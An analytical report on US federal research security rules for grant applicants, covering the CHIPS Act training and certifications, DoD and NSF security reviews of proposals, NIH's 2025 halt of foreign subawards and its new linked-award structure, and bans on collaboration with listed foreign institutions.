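Congress passed the act six months after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, and section 10637 addresses the complaint that research security policies single out Chinese scientists. It requires agencies to carry out the act's research security provisions in a way that does not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. The talent program test complies on its face, since it applies equally to American-born and Chinese-born professors with contracts in Chengdu. But scientists who trained in China are more likely to receive such offers, so a neutral test can still affect them most. The section gives agencies no standard for distinguishing this uneven effect from discrimination.

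### Training and the $50 million threshold

Section 10634 requires all senior/key personnel to certify that they completed research security training within the 12 months before the application, and their employer must certify it too. The training covers cybersecurity, international collaboration, foreign interference, the proper use of funds, disclosure, and conflicts of interest and commitment. NSF and three other agencies released four online modules in January 2024, and the NSF-funded SECURE Center later condensed them into one. According to NSF, the condensed module is accepted by NSF, NIH and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture.

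The formal security program is a separate duty that applies only to covered institutions. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024), issued on 9 July 2024, defined these as universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centers that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money, averaged over three years in 2022 dollars.

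A covered institution has to certify four things:

- **Cybersecurity.** A university must have a program that follows guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within a year of its publication.
- **Foreign travel.** Senior/key personnel who travel abroad for work take security training at least once every six years. The institution also keeps a record of trips where an agency decides that an award's risks call for it.
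- **Research security training.** The institution ensures that all its senior/key personnel complete it.
- **Export controls.** People who work with controlled technology take a course on the rules.

A 2023 draft had been stricter. In *OSTP Releases Research Security Guidance* (2024), FABBS, an association of behavioral and brain science societies, welcomed the flexibility of the final version, which lets institutions build on programs they already run. It also noted that agencies kept considerable power to change the requirements. To limit this, Prabhakar's guidelines tell agencies to consider first whether they could address a concern through the terms of a single award.

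A nonprofit with a $600,000 NSF award and eight employees does not need such a program, but it must still keep the contracts that document its senior/key personnel's foreign ties. For an AI safety group that recruits abroad, collecting these contracts from every senior researcher may be most of the compliance work.

The nonprofit is also exempt from reporting foreign gifts to NSF. Universities file that report each year for the 12 months ending on 30 June, even if they have nothing to declare. The $50,000 threshold applies to the total from each source, and gifts include loans, equipment time and research data as well as money. NSF attributes a person's gift to their country of citizenship, or of residence if that is unknown. If a nonprofit takes money from a Chinese source and passes some of it to a university, NSF treats the nonprofit as an intermediary and the university must declare the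 support.

### Penalties

Section 223 lets an agency act against a researcher only if the researcher knowingly failed to disclose support. The agency may reject the application, suspend or terminate the award, or cut off its own funding to that person, temporarily or permanently. It may also refer the case to investigators or seek debarment, which shuts the person out of funding across the government.

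An agency can use the same sanctions against the employer only if the employer failed to certify that its staff knew the rules, knew of an omission and did not correct it before applying, or is owned, controlled or substantially influenced by the person who hid the support. The last condition matters most to small groups. One professor would rarely have that much influence over a university, but a nonprofit's founder who is also its lead scientist easily could.

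Section 10633 lets agencies act even when a researcher has disclosed everything. An agency can demand a copy of a researcher's foreign contract, and if the contract's obligations interfere with the funded work or duplicate it, the agency can remove the researcher, reduce the award or end it. The U.S. Code requires the agency to prove allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. The agency should give the researcher a chance to reply and appeal, but only "as practicable".

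The largest sums come from the False Claims Act, which both common forms cite above the signature line. The act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can collect triple damages plus a penalty for each claim, and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for a share. Employers can be liable because they apply for the grants and draw the money. The Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5 million to settle allegations under the act. Section 223's limits on sanctions against employers would not prevent such a case today, because they restrict funding agencies and do not change the False Claims Act.

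The common forms make these cases easier to judge. Before 2023, a scientist could often argue that the agency had never clearly asked about an unpaid title or a visiting student. Applicants can now find out what to list from the new instructions, which protects careful applicants but weakens that defense for everyone else.

### Common rules on different dates

Section 223 and the CHIPS Act both direct the White House science office to keep requirements consistent across agencies. The main results are the forms and the shared training module. The dates have been much less consistent, as the table shows.

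| Agency | Training certification | Talent program certification |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Applications due after 1 May 2025 | On the support form |
| Agriculture | In force by September 2025, with yearly renewal | On the common forms |
| NSF | From 2 December 2025 | On both forms, and yearly for lead scientists |
| NIH | Due dates from 25 May 2026 | On both forms, and yearly in progress reports |
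| NASA | From 5 August 2026 | On the support form |
| Defense | No department-wide requirement as of September 2025 | Varies by office; DARPA requires it |

Congress had told agencies to set up the training requirement by August 2023, so NASA was three years late. In 2025, NIH announced that from 25 January 2026 applicants would need the training and covered institutions would have to certify a complete security program. It withdrew the notice in late September, according to COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025). The government had not yet finished the cybersecurity standards or the foreign travel training, so institutions would have had to certify a program that was still partly undefined.

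NIH then reissued the training requirement alone. The University of Maine's *Updated NIH Research Security Training Requirements* (2026) reports that a further notice in late March 2026 put it into effect for due dates from 25 May. Since October 2025, NIH has also required training on how to disclose support, but one course now satisfies both requirements, according to the University of Rochester's *Update NIH Research Security Training Requirements*.

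The deadline for covered institutions to have their full programs in place is less clear. Agencies had to send their plans to the White House by 9 January 2025, and none has been made public, according to the Congressional Research Service. Institutions then have 18 months to set up their programs. The Service counts this period from the day an agency submitted its plan, which would put the last deadline in July 2026. Under Prabhakar's guidelines, the period starts when the plan takes effect, up to six months after submission, which would allow until January 2027.

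The forms vary less than the dates, but agencies can still depart from them. AIP reported that the 2024 White House instructions let agencies collect more information to protect classified, export-controlled or otherwise legally protected research. COGR's table shows other differences as of 30 September 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency had its own support form. NIST asked applicants for a written plan on talent programs, conflicts and training, even if they had no formal security program. The Energy Department had proposed a separate policy on conflicts of commitment that no other agency required.

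The government estimates that each disclosure form takes two hours to complete. A proposal with five senior/key personnel, who file two forms each, takes about 20 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs applicants $2,000, whether or not they win the award. The estimate leaves out training, storing contracts and the time administrators spend checking entries. But not all of the 20 hours are new, since agencies asked for similar information before 2021, and researchers who apply to several agencies save time when they all accept the same format.

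These costs weigh more on small groups, because a group that submits two proposals a year has to learn the same rules as a large university that can spread a compliance office across thousands. Frequent revisions make this worse. According to UCSF, NSF delayed its new grant guide while OMB rewrites the Uniform Guidance, and has been issuing supplements to the 2024 edition instead. NSF released a draft of the new guide in July 2026. The draft would add the training and risk-assessment requirements to the guide and expand NSF's power to remove a lead scientist or end an award, including when the agency's priorities change, according to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026). The public comment period closed on 24 August 2026.

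## 2019 to 2025: agencies review proposals for security risk

After researchers disclose their foreign ties, agencies must decide which ties matter and what to do about them. Between 2019 and 2025, the main funding agencies each developed their own way of doing this. The Department of Defense mainly judges the researcher's ties. NSF also considers what the research could be used for, partly on the advice of JASON, a scientific advisory group.

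### JASON's advice to NSF

In 2019 NSF asked JASON how to respond to fears that other countries were exploiting the openness of American universities. According to the summary in JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), the group found the concern about China justified, citing poor reporting of outside commitments and collaborations that lacked reciprocity. But it found that American science depended on foreign talent and that new limits on access to fundamental research would do significant harm. It advised NSF to treat honest disclosure of outside commitments as part of research integrity.

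Congress later asked NSF for a list of research areas that could affect national security, and NSF went back to JASON for advice on how to draw it up. NSF also asked about using the rules for "controlled unclassified information", which is material that is not secret but must be protected by those who hold it. In its 2024 report, JASON advised against keeping a list and called those rules a blunt tool.

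JASON objected to a list because projects in the same field can carry very different risks. A precision clock, for example, is a quantum sensor, but it is important to the military only if it is also small and uses little power. A list detailed enough to capture such differences would be too unwieldy to maintain. JASON told NSF to judge each project by whether its results would have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security, and by how close they were to a working technology. The proposed uses of early research usually change as the field matures, so early restrictions may protect an application that is never developed.

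For sensitive projects, JASON favored mild measures such as extra training, more frequent progress reports or a narrower scope, all of which leave the research open. A project with stricter controls, such as excluding certain people or approving papers before publication, would lose its exemption from export controls. JASON expected very few NSF projects to need the stricter controls.

JASON warned that broader controls would burden universities, shut out foreign students and leave fewer scientists able to review the work. Computer systems that hold controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and some universities had already said they would not accept grants on such terms. JASON also doubted that the controls would stop a determined foreign government. It thought controls made most sense where the United States was well ahead, because in a close race the burden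 might cause American researchers to fall behind.

JASON considered only military uses, so its report does not address some officials' concern that Chinese companies will commercialize American research first. The group also found that the Chinese government was steering basic research toward military needs and restricting the flow of information out of the country, which might severely limit what Americans gain from working with Chinese institutions.

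### The Defense Department's decision matrix

The Department of Defense was already reviewing researchers' foreign ties by then. In 2021, its research agency DARPA began rating the ties of senior/key personnel on a scale from low to very high. In June 2023, the Department issued a common policy for all its offices and a decision matrix that matches each kind of tie to a response. COGR reports that DARPA adopted this policy and later the revised matrix of May 2025.

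As the Department of Defense presented the policy to universities, officials first select fundamental research proposals on technical merit, then review every selected proposal for security risk. They compare the researchers' disclosures with public information, which can include publications, CVs and social media posts, and repeat the check with each annual progress report. They are also instructed not to discourage international collaboration or delay awards that need no measures to reduce risk.

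The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* covers four factors: talent programs, funding, patents and ties to organizations on restricted-party lists. More recent ties call for stronger measures. The cut-off dates include 10 October 2019, when the Department's research chief, Michael Griffin, wrote to universities about research security, and 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law.

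Columbia University's *DOD Researcher Disclosure Requirements* dates the current version to 9 March 2026. That version, in which the Department calls itself the Department of War (2026), uses a single five-year look-back period. The table compares the two versions.

| Finding about a researcher | 2023 matrix | 2026 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a malign talent program now | Reject, from 9 August 2024 | Reject |
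| Belonged to one in the past | Mitigation required if after August 2022, recommended back to October 2019, suggested before that | Mitigation required if within five years |
| Received money from a country of concern | Required if current, recommended back to October 2019, suggested before that | Required if within five years |
| Patented a US-funded invention in a country of concern first | Required if the proposal omitted it, recommended if disclosed | Required if within five years |
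| Held a post at a listed organization, with pay or another reward | Required if after October 2019, recommended before that | Required if within five years |
| Held a post there with no reward | Required if after August 2022, recommended back to October 2019, suggested before that | Required if within five years |
| Wrote a paper with someone at a listed organization | Suggested if after October 2019 | Required if within five years |

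Under the 2023 version, officials had to reject a proposal if it required mitigation and none was possible. From August 2024 they also had to reject proposals from any employer, whether a university or a small nonprofit, that had no policy against joining malign talent programs.

The 2026 version of the matrix drops old ties sooner but is stricter about recent ones. A scientist who left a Chinese talent program in 2018 could face suggested mitigation under the original version but needs none under the current one. Co-authorship, however, has moved from the mildest category to required mitigation, and reviewers now check affiliations against 13 lists, up from four. They use the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so a paper can count against a researcher even if a co-author's Chinese university was not yet listed when the paper appeared.

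Neither version prescribes a set of mitigation measures. Under the 2026 matrix, program officials decide what to require case by case, so two offices may require different measures for the same researcher. The fiscal 2024 defense authorization act gives individuals some protection. According to AAU, it requires the Department to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with institutions on the Section 1286 list and to give them a way to appeal.

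The Energy Department's framework covers loans as well as research awards. Its reviewers consider both who owns or controls the applicant and the foreign connections of project staff. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, the framework sets no fixed look-back period but uses 2019 as a baseline year. Reviewers also consider whether the researcher has ended a past activity.

### NSF's TRUST framework

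NSF announced its own review method in June 2024 in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)*. Its research security staff check whether senior/key personnel have current posts or research support that raise concern, and whether they have failed to disclose any posts or support. A team of five or six program staff, subject experts and security staff then reviews these findings and considers whether the research has foreseeable national security uses. Officials from national security agencies can observe when needed.

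Publications can expose undisclosed ties. In one case that NSF describes, an abstract credited an NSF award made to an American university but listed only authors from foreign organizations. One of them was the award's lead scientist, who had gone on extended leave to visit family abroad. The leave coincided with a foreign appointment that the scientist had not disclosed. NSF suspended the award, and the university agreed to end it and return the money it had received since the leave began.

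When the review team confirms a concern, NSF and the university look for ways to reduce the risk. *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) reported several options described by Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief research security official. NSF might explain the possible security applications to the researchers, ask them to give up funding from a worrying source, or require more frequent reports. If those reports showed the work moving into a sensitive area, NSF might ask defense officials whether the work belonged with them.

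NSF followed JASON's advice to judge projects one at a time but moved the security review later. JASON wanted lead scientists to assess their own projects when they applied, and NSF program officers to check those assessments before peer review. Under TRUST, the security review comes after merit review. This saves a lot of work because NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds about a quarter of them. But applicants learn of a security problem only when they are close to winning an award.

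NSF planned to introduce TRUST in three phases. It would first try the framework on quantum research proposals in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. It would then add other key technologies named in the CHIPS and Science Act, and finally cover all of them. Keiser said NSF would consider adding AI, among other fields, if the pilot succeeded. She also told the National Academies that her office was "very nervous" about reviewing all NSF grants this way because there were so many.

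Stony Brook University's more recent *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* describes TRUST as NSF's general framework for assessing proposals, without limiting it to quantum research. It mentions extra scrutiny for critical and emerging technologies, which normally include AI. NSF therefore seems to have gone beyond the pilot, but the guidance does not show when or how fully NSF extended the reviews to AI proposals.

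In July 2025, NSF also reserved the right, in Important Notice No. 149, to use analytical tools to check proposals and awards for information that senior/key personnel had failed to disclose. The notice is not limited to particular technologies. NSF had planned to apply it from 10 October 2025, but a government shutdown delayed it until 2 December. NSF says awards made before that date are exempt from the new requirements.

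GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that NSF and NASA had documented how they identify improper foreign influence but not how they mitigate the risk once they find it. A university negotiating with NSF therefore has little basis for judging whether the agency is treating its researcher like others in the same position.

### One proposal under two reviews

Suppose a professor at an American university wants funding to make image-recognition models harder to fool. In spring 2026 she sends versions of her proposal to DARPA and NSF. In 2024 she wrote a paper with a professor at Beihang University, which is on the Entity List. She has never held a post in China or received Chinese funding, and she is not working with her co-author on any current project.

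DARPA selects her proposal on its scientific merit, and its security reviewers then find the Beihang paper. They must require mitigation under the 2026 matrix, which was only a suggestion under the 2023 version. DARPA and the university might agree that she will take extra training and report any new foreign collaborators. The 2026 matrix also states that co-authorship should not be a basis for rejecting a proposal, so it is unclear what officials should do if the university refuses every measure they offer.

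If the proposal named the Beihang professor as a partner, the Department could not fund it even with mitigation, because it now prohibits funding for fundamental research in collaboration with listed institutions such as Beihang.

A researcher applying to NSF lists her recent co-authors on a separate form, which the agency uses to avoid choosing peer reviewers with conflicts of interest. Under TRUST as NSF announced it, a past paper is neither a position nor research support, so it would not by itself raise a concern about her foreign ties. But if the paper's acknowledgments mention a Chinese grant, NSF staff may ask whether the grant supported her work. She did not have to disclose the grant if it supported only her co-author.

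If NSF applies the full review to her proposal, the team will also consider how others could use the results. Research on fooling image-recognition models can help people attack them as well as defend them. By JASON's standard, a general method tested on public photographs would probably cause little concern, because any military use is distant and hard to predict. A method for protecting a particular drone's targeting software would cause more concern, regardless of who her co-authors were.

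NSF could therefore fund her without conditions while DARPA required mitigation because of the same paper. NSF plans to prohibit collaboration with listed institutions on its awards from fiscal 2027, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover a finished paper from an earlier project. Keiser acknowledged that reviews were inconsistent and said it was "just not okay" for agencies to impose three different mitigation plans on one researcher, though she feared that a common approach would suit the least demanding agency.

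### How often agencies refuse, and whether it works

The Department of Defense requires its offices to report twice a year how many proposals they have reviewed and rejected, and why, so it should know its rejection rate. The published matrices and NSF's announcement of TRUST include no totals for proposals flagged, mitigated or rejected. They therefore do not show whether rejection is rare or how often mitigation is enough.

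Officials also know little about the effects of these reviews. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Jason Day of the Department of Defense said there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies. GAO found that none of the five agencies it examined, including Defense, Energy, NIH and NSF, had assessed whether its safeguards gave reasonable assurance against discrimination. Without those assessments, the agencies cannot yet show that they comply with the CHIPS and Science Act, which forbids such discrimination.

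Critics in Congress think the reviews have been too weak. The House Select Committee on China counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that came from research funded by the Defense Department and involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of them involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industry. The department's 2023 policy clearly had not ended such work. But research takes years to reach publication, so many of these papers probably came from awards made before the policy existed, which makes the count weak evidence about how well officials have reviewed new proposals.

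Keiser argued that NSF should prefer mitigation to refusal because a rejected researcher might seek the money elsewhere. Refusing a proposal does not make the idea secret or stop the researcher from pursuing it. If a company, private foundation or foreign funder paid for the work, NSF would receive no progress reports and have no say over the partners. This could realistically happen in AI, where much of the funding is private.

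The argument is weaker when a project depends on federal money, because refusing to fund it could delay or end the work. Refusal would at least keep the government from paying for research that benefits a foreign military. Mitigation also relies on researchers being candid. Kelvin Droegemeier, who ran the White House science office in the first Trump administration, told Keiser that applicants would probably write their proposals to avoid triggering a mitigation plan. The worrying features might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny.

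Keiser replied that program officers were increasingly bringing concerns to her office, and that most proved harmless or needed only fuller disclosure. But program officers can raise only the problems they notice. Her case for mitigation is strongest when the risk comes from the research topic and the researcher is open about it. It is much weaker when the researcher has already hidden a foreign contract, because NSF would be relying on that person's reports. JASON warned about controls, but accepted that declining to fund a project, or sending it to an agency such as the Department of Defense, might sometimes be most prudent.

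## May 2025 to 2026: NIH ends foreign subawards and builds a replacement

NSF and the Department of Defense judge foreign ties one proposal at a time. In May 2025, NIH instead stopped funding foreign subawards altogether, including those to Canada and Britain as well as China, until it could set up a new way to pay foreign partners. Researchers could not apply under the general replacement for almost a year.

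### What stopped on 1 May 2025

NIH (2025) published a notice on 1 May that took effect the same day. NIH would no longer issue an award that included a subaward to a foreign organization, and it would not consider requests to add a foreign partner to a project already under way. Recipients could still pay foreign consultants and buy unique equipment or supplies from foreign vendors. NIH continued to make grants directly to foreign institutions.

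The notice applied to existing awards from their next annual renewal, although NIH said it would not revise them retroactively and Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH blocks US grant recipients from funding foreign collaborators* reported that current awards were unaffected. NIH has typically approved a grant for four or five years but released the money a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). A team in the second year of a five-year project could therefore lose its foreign partner's funding within months, even if it had followed every rule.

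At renewal, a recipient could move the foreign work to the United States and keep the money. If the project could not continue without the foreign partner, NIH would negotiate an end to the grant. NIH called the halt a "temporary pause" and suggested that researchers might also suspend their work and reapply later. It offered money to wind down work at foreign sites where stopping abruptly could harm patients or laboratory animals.

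NIH made about 3,700 foreign subawards in 2024 and spends about $500 million a year on them, roughly 1 percent of its budget, according to *Nature* figures repeated by Becker's. The money matters a great deal to some institutions. Johns Hopkins University's *Navigating changes to NIH foreign subawards* (2025) counted about 170 affected grants, with spending of about $28 million that year. The largest foreign recipients included institutions in Canada, Haiti, South Africa, Kenya and Britain, according to Science|Business' *Trump halts new NIH grants to international health-research partners*. South African researchers also faced a separate NIH funding ban. In August 2026, *NIH Lifts Ban On Research In South Africa* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that it had ended.

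### Whether NIH's reasons support a halt

Recipients must report every subaward of $30,000 or more to a public database. As its first reason for ending foreign subawards, NIH said that some recipients did not do so accurately. It argued that it could not protect national security without knowing where the money went.

The second reason was NIH's experience with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that received NIH money through a subaward from EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *New NIH Foreign Subaward Structure Enhances National Security of NIH Funded Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the laboratory had refused to hand over notebooks NIH demanded. He blamed a system that left grantees to police their own subrecipients.

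The Wuhan case is a good argument for changing the structure of these awards. NIH had no agreement with the laboratory, so it could only press EcoHealth, which could not get the documents either. A direct award would have given NIH its own right to demand them, but it might not have produced the notebooks. The laboratory had cooperated with EcoHealth for several years and stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, according to the HHS inspector general's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. Under either system, NIH's main way to punish a refusal is to stop paying.

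In the audit, the inspector general also blamed NIH for not following up on a late EcoHealth progress report until nearly two years after it was due. The office recommended closer monitoring, documentation and reporting for recipients with foreign partners, but it did not recommend that NIH stop funding those partners.

GAO's *Federal Research* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. It traced seven subawards, totaling more than $2 million, to three Chinese institutions between 2014 and 2021, and recommended that NIH improve its oversight more quickly. In January 2024 NIH clarified that foreign subrecipients must give the American recipient access to their notebooks and data at least once a year. NIH later blocked further money on certain grants until staff had accepted the latest progress report. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented.

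Bhattacharya nevertheless cited the GAO report to a House committee in March 2026 to defend the new system. In *Foreign collaboration* (2026), the group 27 UNIHTED objected that NIH had dealt with GAO's concern before he arrived. Its members are current and recent NIH staff who strongly oppose him, but GAO's record supports them on this point. Still, GAO's decision shows only that NIH had done what GAO asked. The new check on progress reports applied to the American recipient, not the foreign partner.

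In March 2025 GAO also reported that 36 percent of federal grant recipients that made subawards had fallen short in reporting them, monitoring them or checking that the subrecipient was eligible, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH tightens reins on subawards, ending the process for foreign recipients*. This failure rate is serious, but it supports the halt less than it first appears to, because it describes American grant management in general and does not show that foreign partners are worse.

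NIH has had trouble monitoring direct awards too. HHS OIG auditors found that NIH had not received 81 of 109 required audit reports for foreign institutions it funded directly in fiscal 2019 and 2020 (*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*). Ten of the reports it did receive required follow-up, and NIH handled seven of those late or not at all. NIH accepted the auditors' recommendations and planned to carry them out by September 2024. But the new system creates many more direct awards, and the administration had dismissed more than 1,000 NIH staff by May 2025, so NIH may not be able to check how all the foreign institutions use the money, even though it will be able to see what it pays each one.

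Critics of the halt mostly accepted its aims. In a letter to NIH published by GHTC, a coalition of global health groups supported more transparency but objected to freezing money before a replacement existed. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *NIH Continues Grant Awards Overhaul With New Limitations on Foreign Subawards* that NIH had not explained in any detail why partners in every foreign country would raise national security concerns.

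The audits justify tighter control, and the Wuhan case gives NIH a reason to want its own agreement with each foreign partner, but neither explains why NIH had to stop paying existing partners. It could have withheld each year's money until the recipient had reported its subawards, while it built the new system for later applicants. NIH also acted before its inspector general had examined the reporting problem directly. HHS OIG announced its *Audit of National Institutes of Health Oversight of Grant Award Recipients' Compliance* (2025) in the same month as the halt, with results due in fiscal 2026.

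### The exception for studies with human subjects

NIH eased the halt on 18 July 2025 for existing projects that involved human subjects at a foreign site. An abrupt stop could have endangered patients in clinical trials, so NIH (2025) allowed its institutes to move each foreign partner's money from the main grant to a separate supplement.

Each supplement covered one foreign organization, and the recipient had to file a separate financial report for it. The recipient could not move money between the main grant and a supplement during the budget year. The option lasted only until the project next had to compete for funding. A foreign laboratory did not qualify if it analyzed data or ran computer models but had no human subjects at its site.

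### How the new awards work

On 12 September 2025, NIH (2025) announced the permanent replacement. The American partner receives one of two new types of award, PF5 for grants or UF5 for cooperative agreements, and the foreign partner receives its own linked award.

Suppose a university in Oregon wants a hospital in Nairobi to test whether an AI model that reads chest scans makes more mistakes on patients in Kenya. Before May 2025, the university would have applied for an ordinary grant and given the hospital a subaward. Now the two submit one application, with a separate part that describes the hospital's work. The hospital signs a letter accepting that it will be a recipient in its own right.

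Reviewers give the whole project one score. They also consider whether the foreign partner offers talent, resources, populations or conditions that are not readily available in the United States or that add to what is already there. Access to the Kenyan patients is a good reason to include a foreign partner, but a partner in London who is just the best person for the job may be harder to justify. After an advisory council also reviews the application, NIH splits it into two awards and can fund the Oregon half while refusing the Nairobi half.

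The table shows how responsibility changes, based on NIH's *Collaborative International Research Awards*, a chapter of its grants manual.

| | Old foreign subaward | New linked award |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the money | NIH pays Oregon, and Oregon pays Nairobi | NIH pays each of them directly |
| Who answers to NIH for Nairobi's spending | Oregon | Nairobi |
| Who monitors Nairobi | Oregon | NIH, although Oregon must confirm that the joint work is on track |
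| Moving money between the partners | Oregon could adjust the subaward | Not allowed |
| Financial reports | Oregon reports on the whole grant | Each files its own |
| Notebooks and data | Nairobi gives Oregon access at least once a year | The same, and NIH can also demand copies |
| Oregon's overhead | Part of the subaward could count toward it | None of Nairobi's costs count |

Under the new structure, the American university is no longer responsible for money it may struggle to track abroad, but it also loses much of its control. If the hospital needs more money halfway through the year, Oregon cannot transfer any, even if it has some to spare. If the two disagree, the university can rely only on the written agreement they must sign beforehand, which covers disputes, authorship and data ownership.

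The hospital takes on more work because it must register in three federal systems and manage its grant under US rules. A large research hospital can probably do this more easily than a small clinic or nonprofit.

Only an American institution can lead one of these projects. Fogarty International Center's *NIH Support of International Research* lists direct grants to foreign institutions, with or without American subrecipients, among the remaining funding options. It lists no option that would let a Kenyan institute lead a project and fund a partner in Uganda.

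The September notice does not exclude particular countries. But Bhattacharya told the House committee that foreign collaboration could continue "not with countries of concern, but with other countries". An American applicant with a Chinese partner could therefore meet the written requirements and still have little chance of funding.

### A year without a general route

NIH had promised the new structure by 30 September 2025. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-155 New Application Structure for NIH-Funded International Collaborations* (2025) reports that applications due after 24 September had to use the new award types, but that on 25 September no call for proposals accepted them.

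NIH released its general call on 20 January 2026 and planned to accept applications from 25 April, according to WashU (2026). The University of Michigan's *NIH Guidance for Foreign Subawards* (2026) lists the first deadline as 26 May. Since 25 September 2026, applicants have also been able to use the new structure for some specialized NIH programs, following the instructions in NIH's *Submitting Applications with International Collaborations* (2026). The option does not cover fellowships, training grants, career awards or small business grants, according to NIH's *Collaborative International Research Project (PF5)*.

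Granted AI (2026), a company that sells grant-writing software, expected the first awards to begin in April 2027. If that is right, the general call had not funded any research by early December 2026, and the first new project will start nearly two years after the halt. It is therefore too early to judge whether the new awards improve oversight.

### Foreign co-authors

The new awards cover only partners that receive NIH money. NIH also monitors unpaid collaboration through a broader category, the "foreign component", which is any significant part of a project done abroad, whoever pays for it.

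On 27 May 2026, NIH told grantees in its *Reminder* (2026) that most co-authorship with researchers abroad counts as a foreign component. Minor help, such as supplying a single reagent, may not count, but grantees should report every foreign co-author as soon as they know of one. If the original call for proposals did not allow foreign components, papers from the grant generally should not have foreign co-authors. NIH said it had increased its oversight without expanding the definition of a foreign component.

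Several grantees had already said that NIH asked them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their annual progress reports, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*, which summarizes reporting by *Science*. Such requests give researchers a reason to drop foreign co-authors from papers before publication, which would make the record of foreign collaboration less accurate.

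The rule affects a large share of NIH's work. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* cites an earlier study that found about 35 percent of NIH-supported papers in 2017 had a co-author at a foreign institution, most often in China.

### A milder rule for American partners

NIH said in May 2025 that it planned to extend the new structure to domestic subawards. So far, it has only required recipients to get its approval before adding an American subrecipient that was not in the original application. This requirement, set out in NIH's *Prior Approval Requirement for Changes to Domestic Subawards* (2026), took effect on 1 June 2026. Existing domestic subawards continue.

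NIH justified this domestic rule in almost the same way as the foreign halt, saying it needs to know about every subaward to enforce the reporting law. It addressed the domestic problem without cutting off funding. American courts and auditors can reach a subrecipient in Ohio more easily than one in Wuhan, which is a reason to treat foreign partners more strictly. But that difference concerns enforcement, and does not explain why a missing database entry should end a partnership with an institution in Toronto but not one in Ohio.

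### Limits on sharing data and samples

NIH has also restricted access to data that researchers can obtain without a grant. On 4 April 2025, according to Fierce Biotech, it barred institutions in China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from certain databases, including a cancer database that Chinese researchers used extensively. This list is longer than the one in the CHIPS and Science Act, which does not name Cuba or Venezuela.

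A separate 2025 NIH policy prevents human biological samples from being sent to the same countries. A Justice Department regulation, the Bulk Data Rule, prevents these countries from getting large collections of sensitive personal data, such as health and genomic records. Universities have been slow to apply these limits. UCLA announced only on 23 October 2026, months after the policies took effect, that it would review sharing with these countries, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026).

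These limits affect AI researchers who train or test models on medical records or genomes. If a team wanted a Chinese laboratory to repeat its tests of a diagnostic model, it might be allowed to publish its method but not to share the patient data. Most tests of general-purpose language models don't use such data.

### Why the halt matters beyond health research

NIH funds little AI safety research because its mission is health, although Bhattacharya made AI one of the agency's priorities in August 2025. A study of why a diagnostic model fails on unfamiliar patients could fit that mission, but a study of deception in general-purpose models usually would not. Few AI safety organizations are therefore likely to have lost a partner because of the halt.

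The halt matters to them mainly because another agency could do the same. NIH declined to release the next year's money while a foreign subaward remained in the budget, so it did not have to accuse any foreign partner of wrongdoing or cancel a grant partway through a budget year. Recipients had little leverage because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, NIH has no legal obligation to fund a project beyond its current budget period. OMB's 2026 proposal would restrict foreign subawards across all agencies.

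An American group that promises a London colleague three years of work on this kind of grant may have secured funding for only one year.

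## 2025 and 2026: from case-by-case review to bans on listed institutions

NIH's halt applied to partners in every foreign country. Congress, the Department of Defense and NSF next took up bans that target organizations named on the restricted-party lists. In 2025, Congress considered the broadest of these, the SAFE Research Act, but left it out of that year's defense authorization act. The Department of Defense then imposed a narrower ban itself, and NSF announced in July 2026 that it would follow.

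| Measure | Foreign organizations covered | What it prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | Those on 12 lists, and unlisted ones that meet a broad test | Federal science awards to university researchers with ties to them in the past five years | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Those on the Section 1286 list | Defense money for universities' fundamental research with them | Law for fiscal 2026 funds |
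| Defense Department policy | Those on 13 lists | The same, and use of their equipment | In effect by 8 May 2026 |
| S. 4525 and H.R. 8901 | Those on more than a dozen named lists and any similar list | Use of any federal research award for joint work with them | Introduced in May 2026 |
| NSF letter 26-022 | Those on 12 lists | Joint work on NSF projects, and posts at or support from them during an award | Announced in July 2026 |

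### What the SAFE Research Act would have done

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote the act and offered it as an amendment to the House's defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would bar federal agencies that pay for outside research from funding any scientist who is affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or whose research collaborator is. The ban would cover ties on the date of the application and in the five years before it.

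It covered senior/key personnel on science, technology, engineering and mathematics awards only if they were affiliated with a university. It would have covered a researcher at an independent AI safety nonprofit only if they also held a university post.

The act defined an affiliation as any partnership, agreement, research or teaching relationship, or "similar transaction". It set no minimum for time or money, so a few weeks as a guest professor could count.

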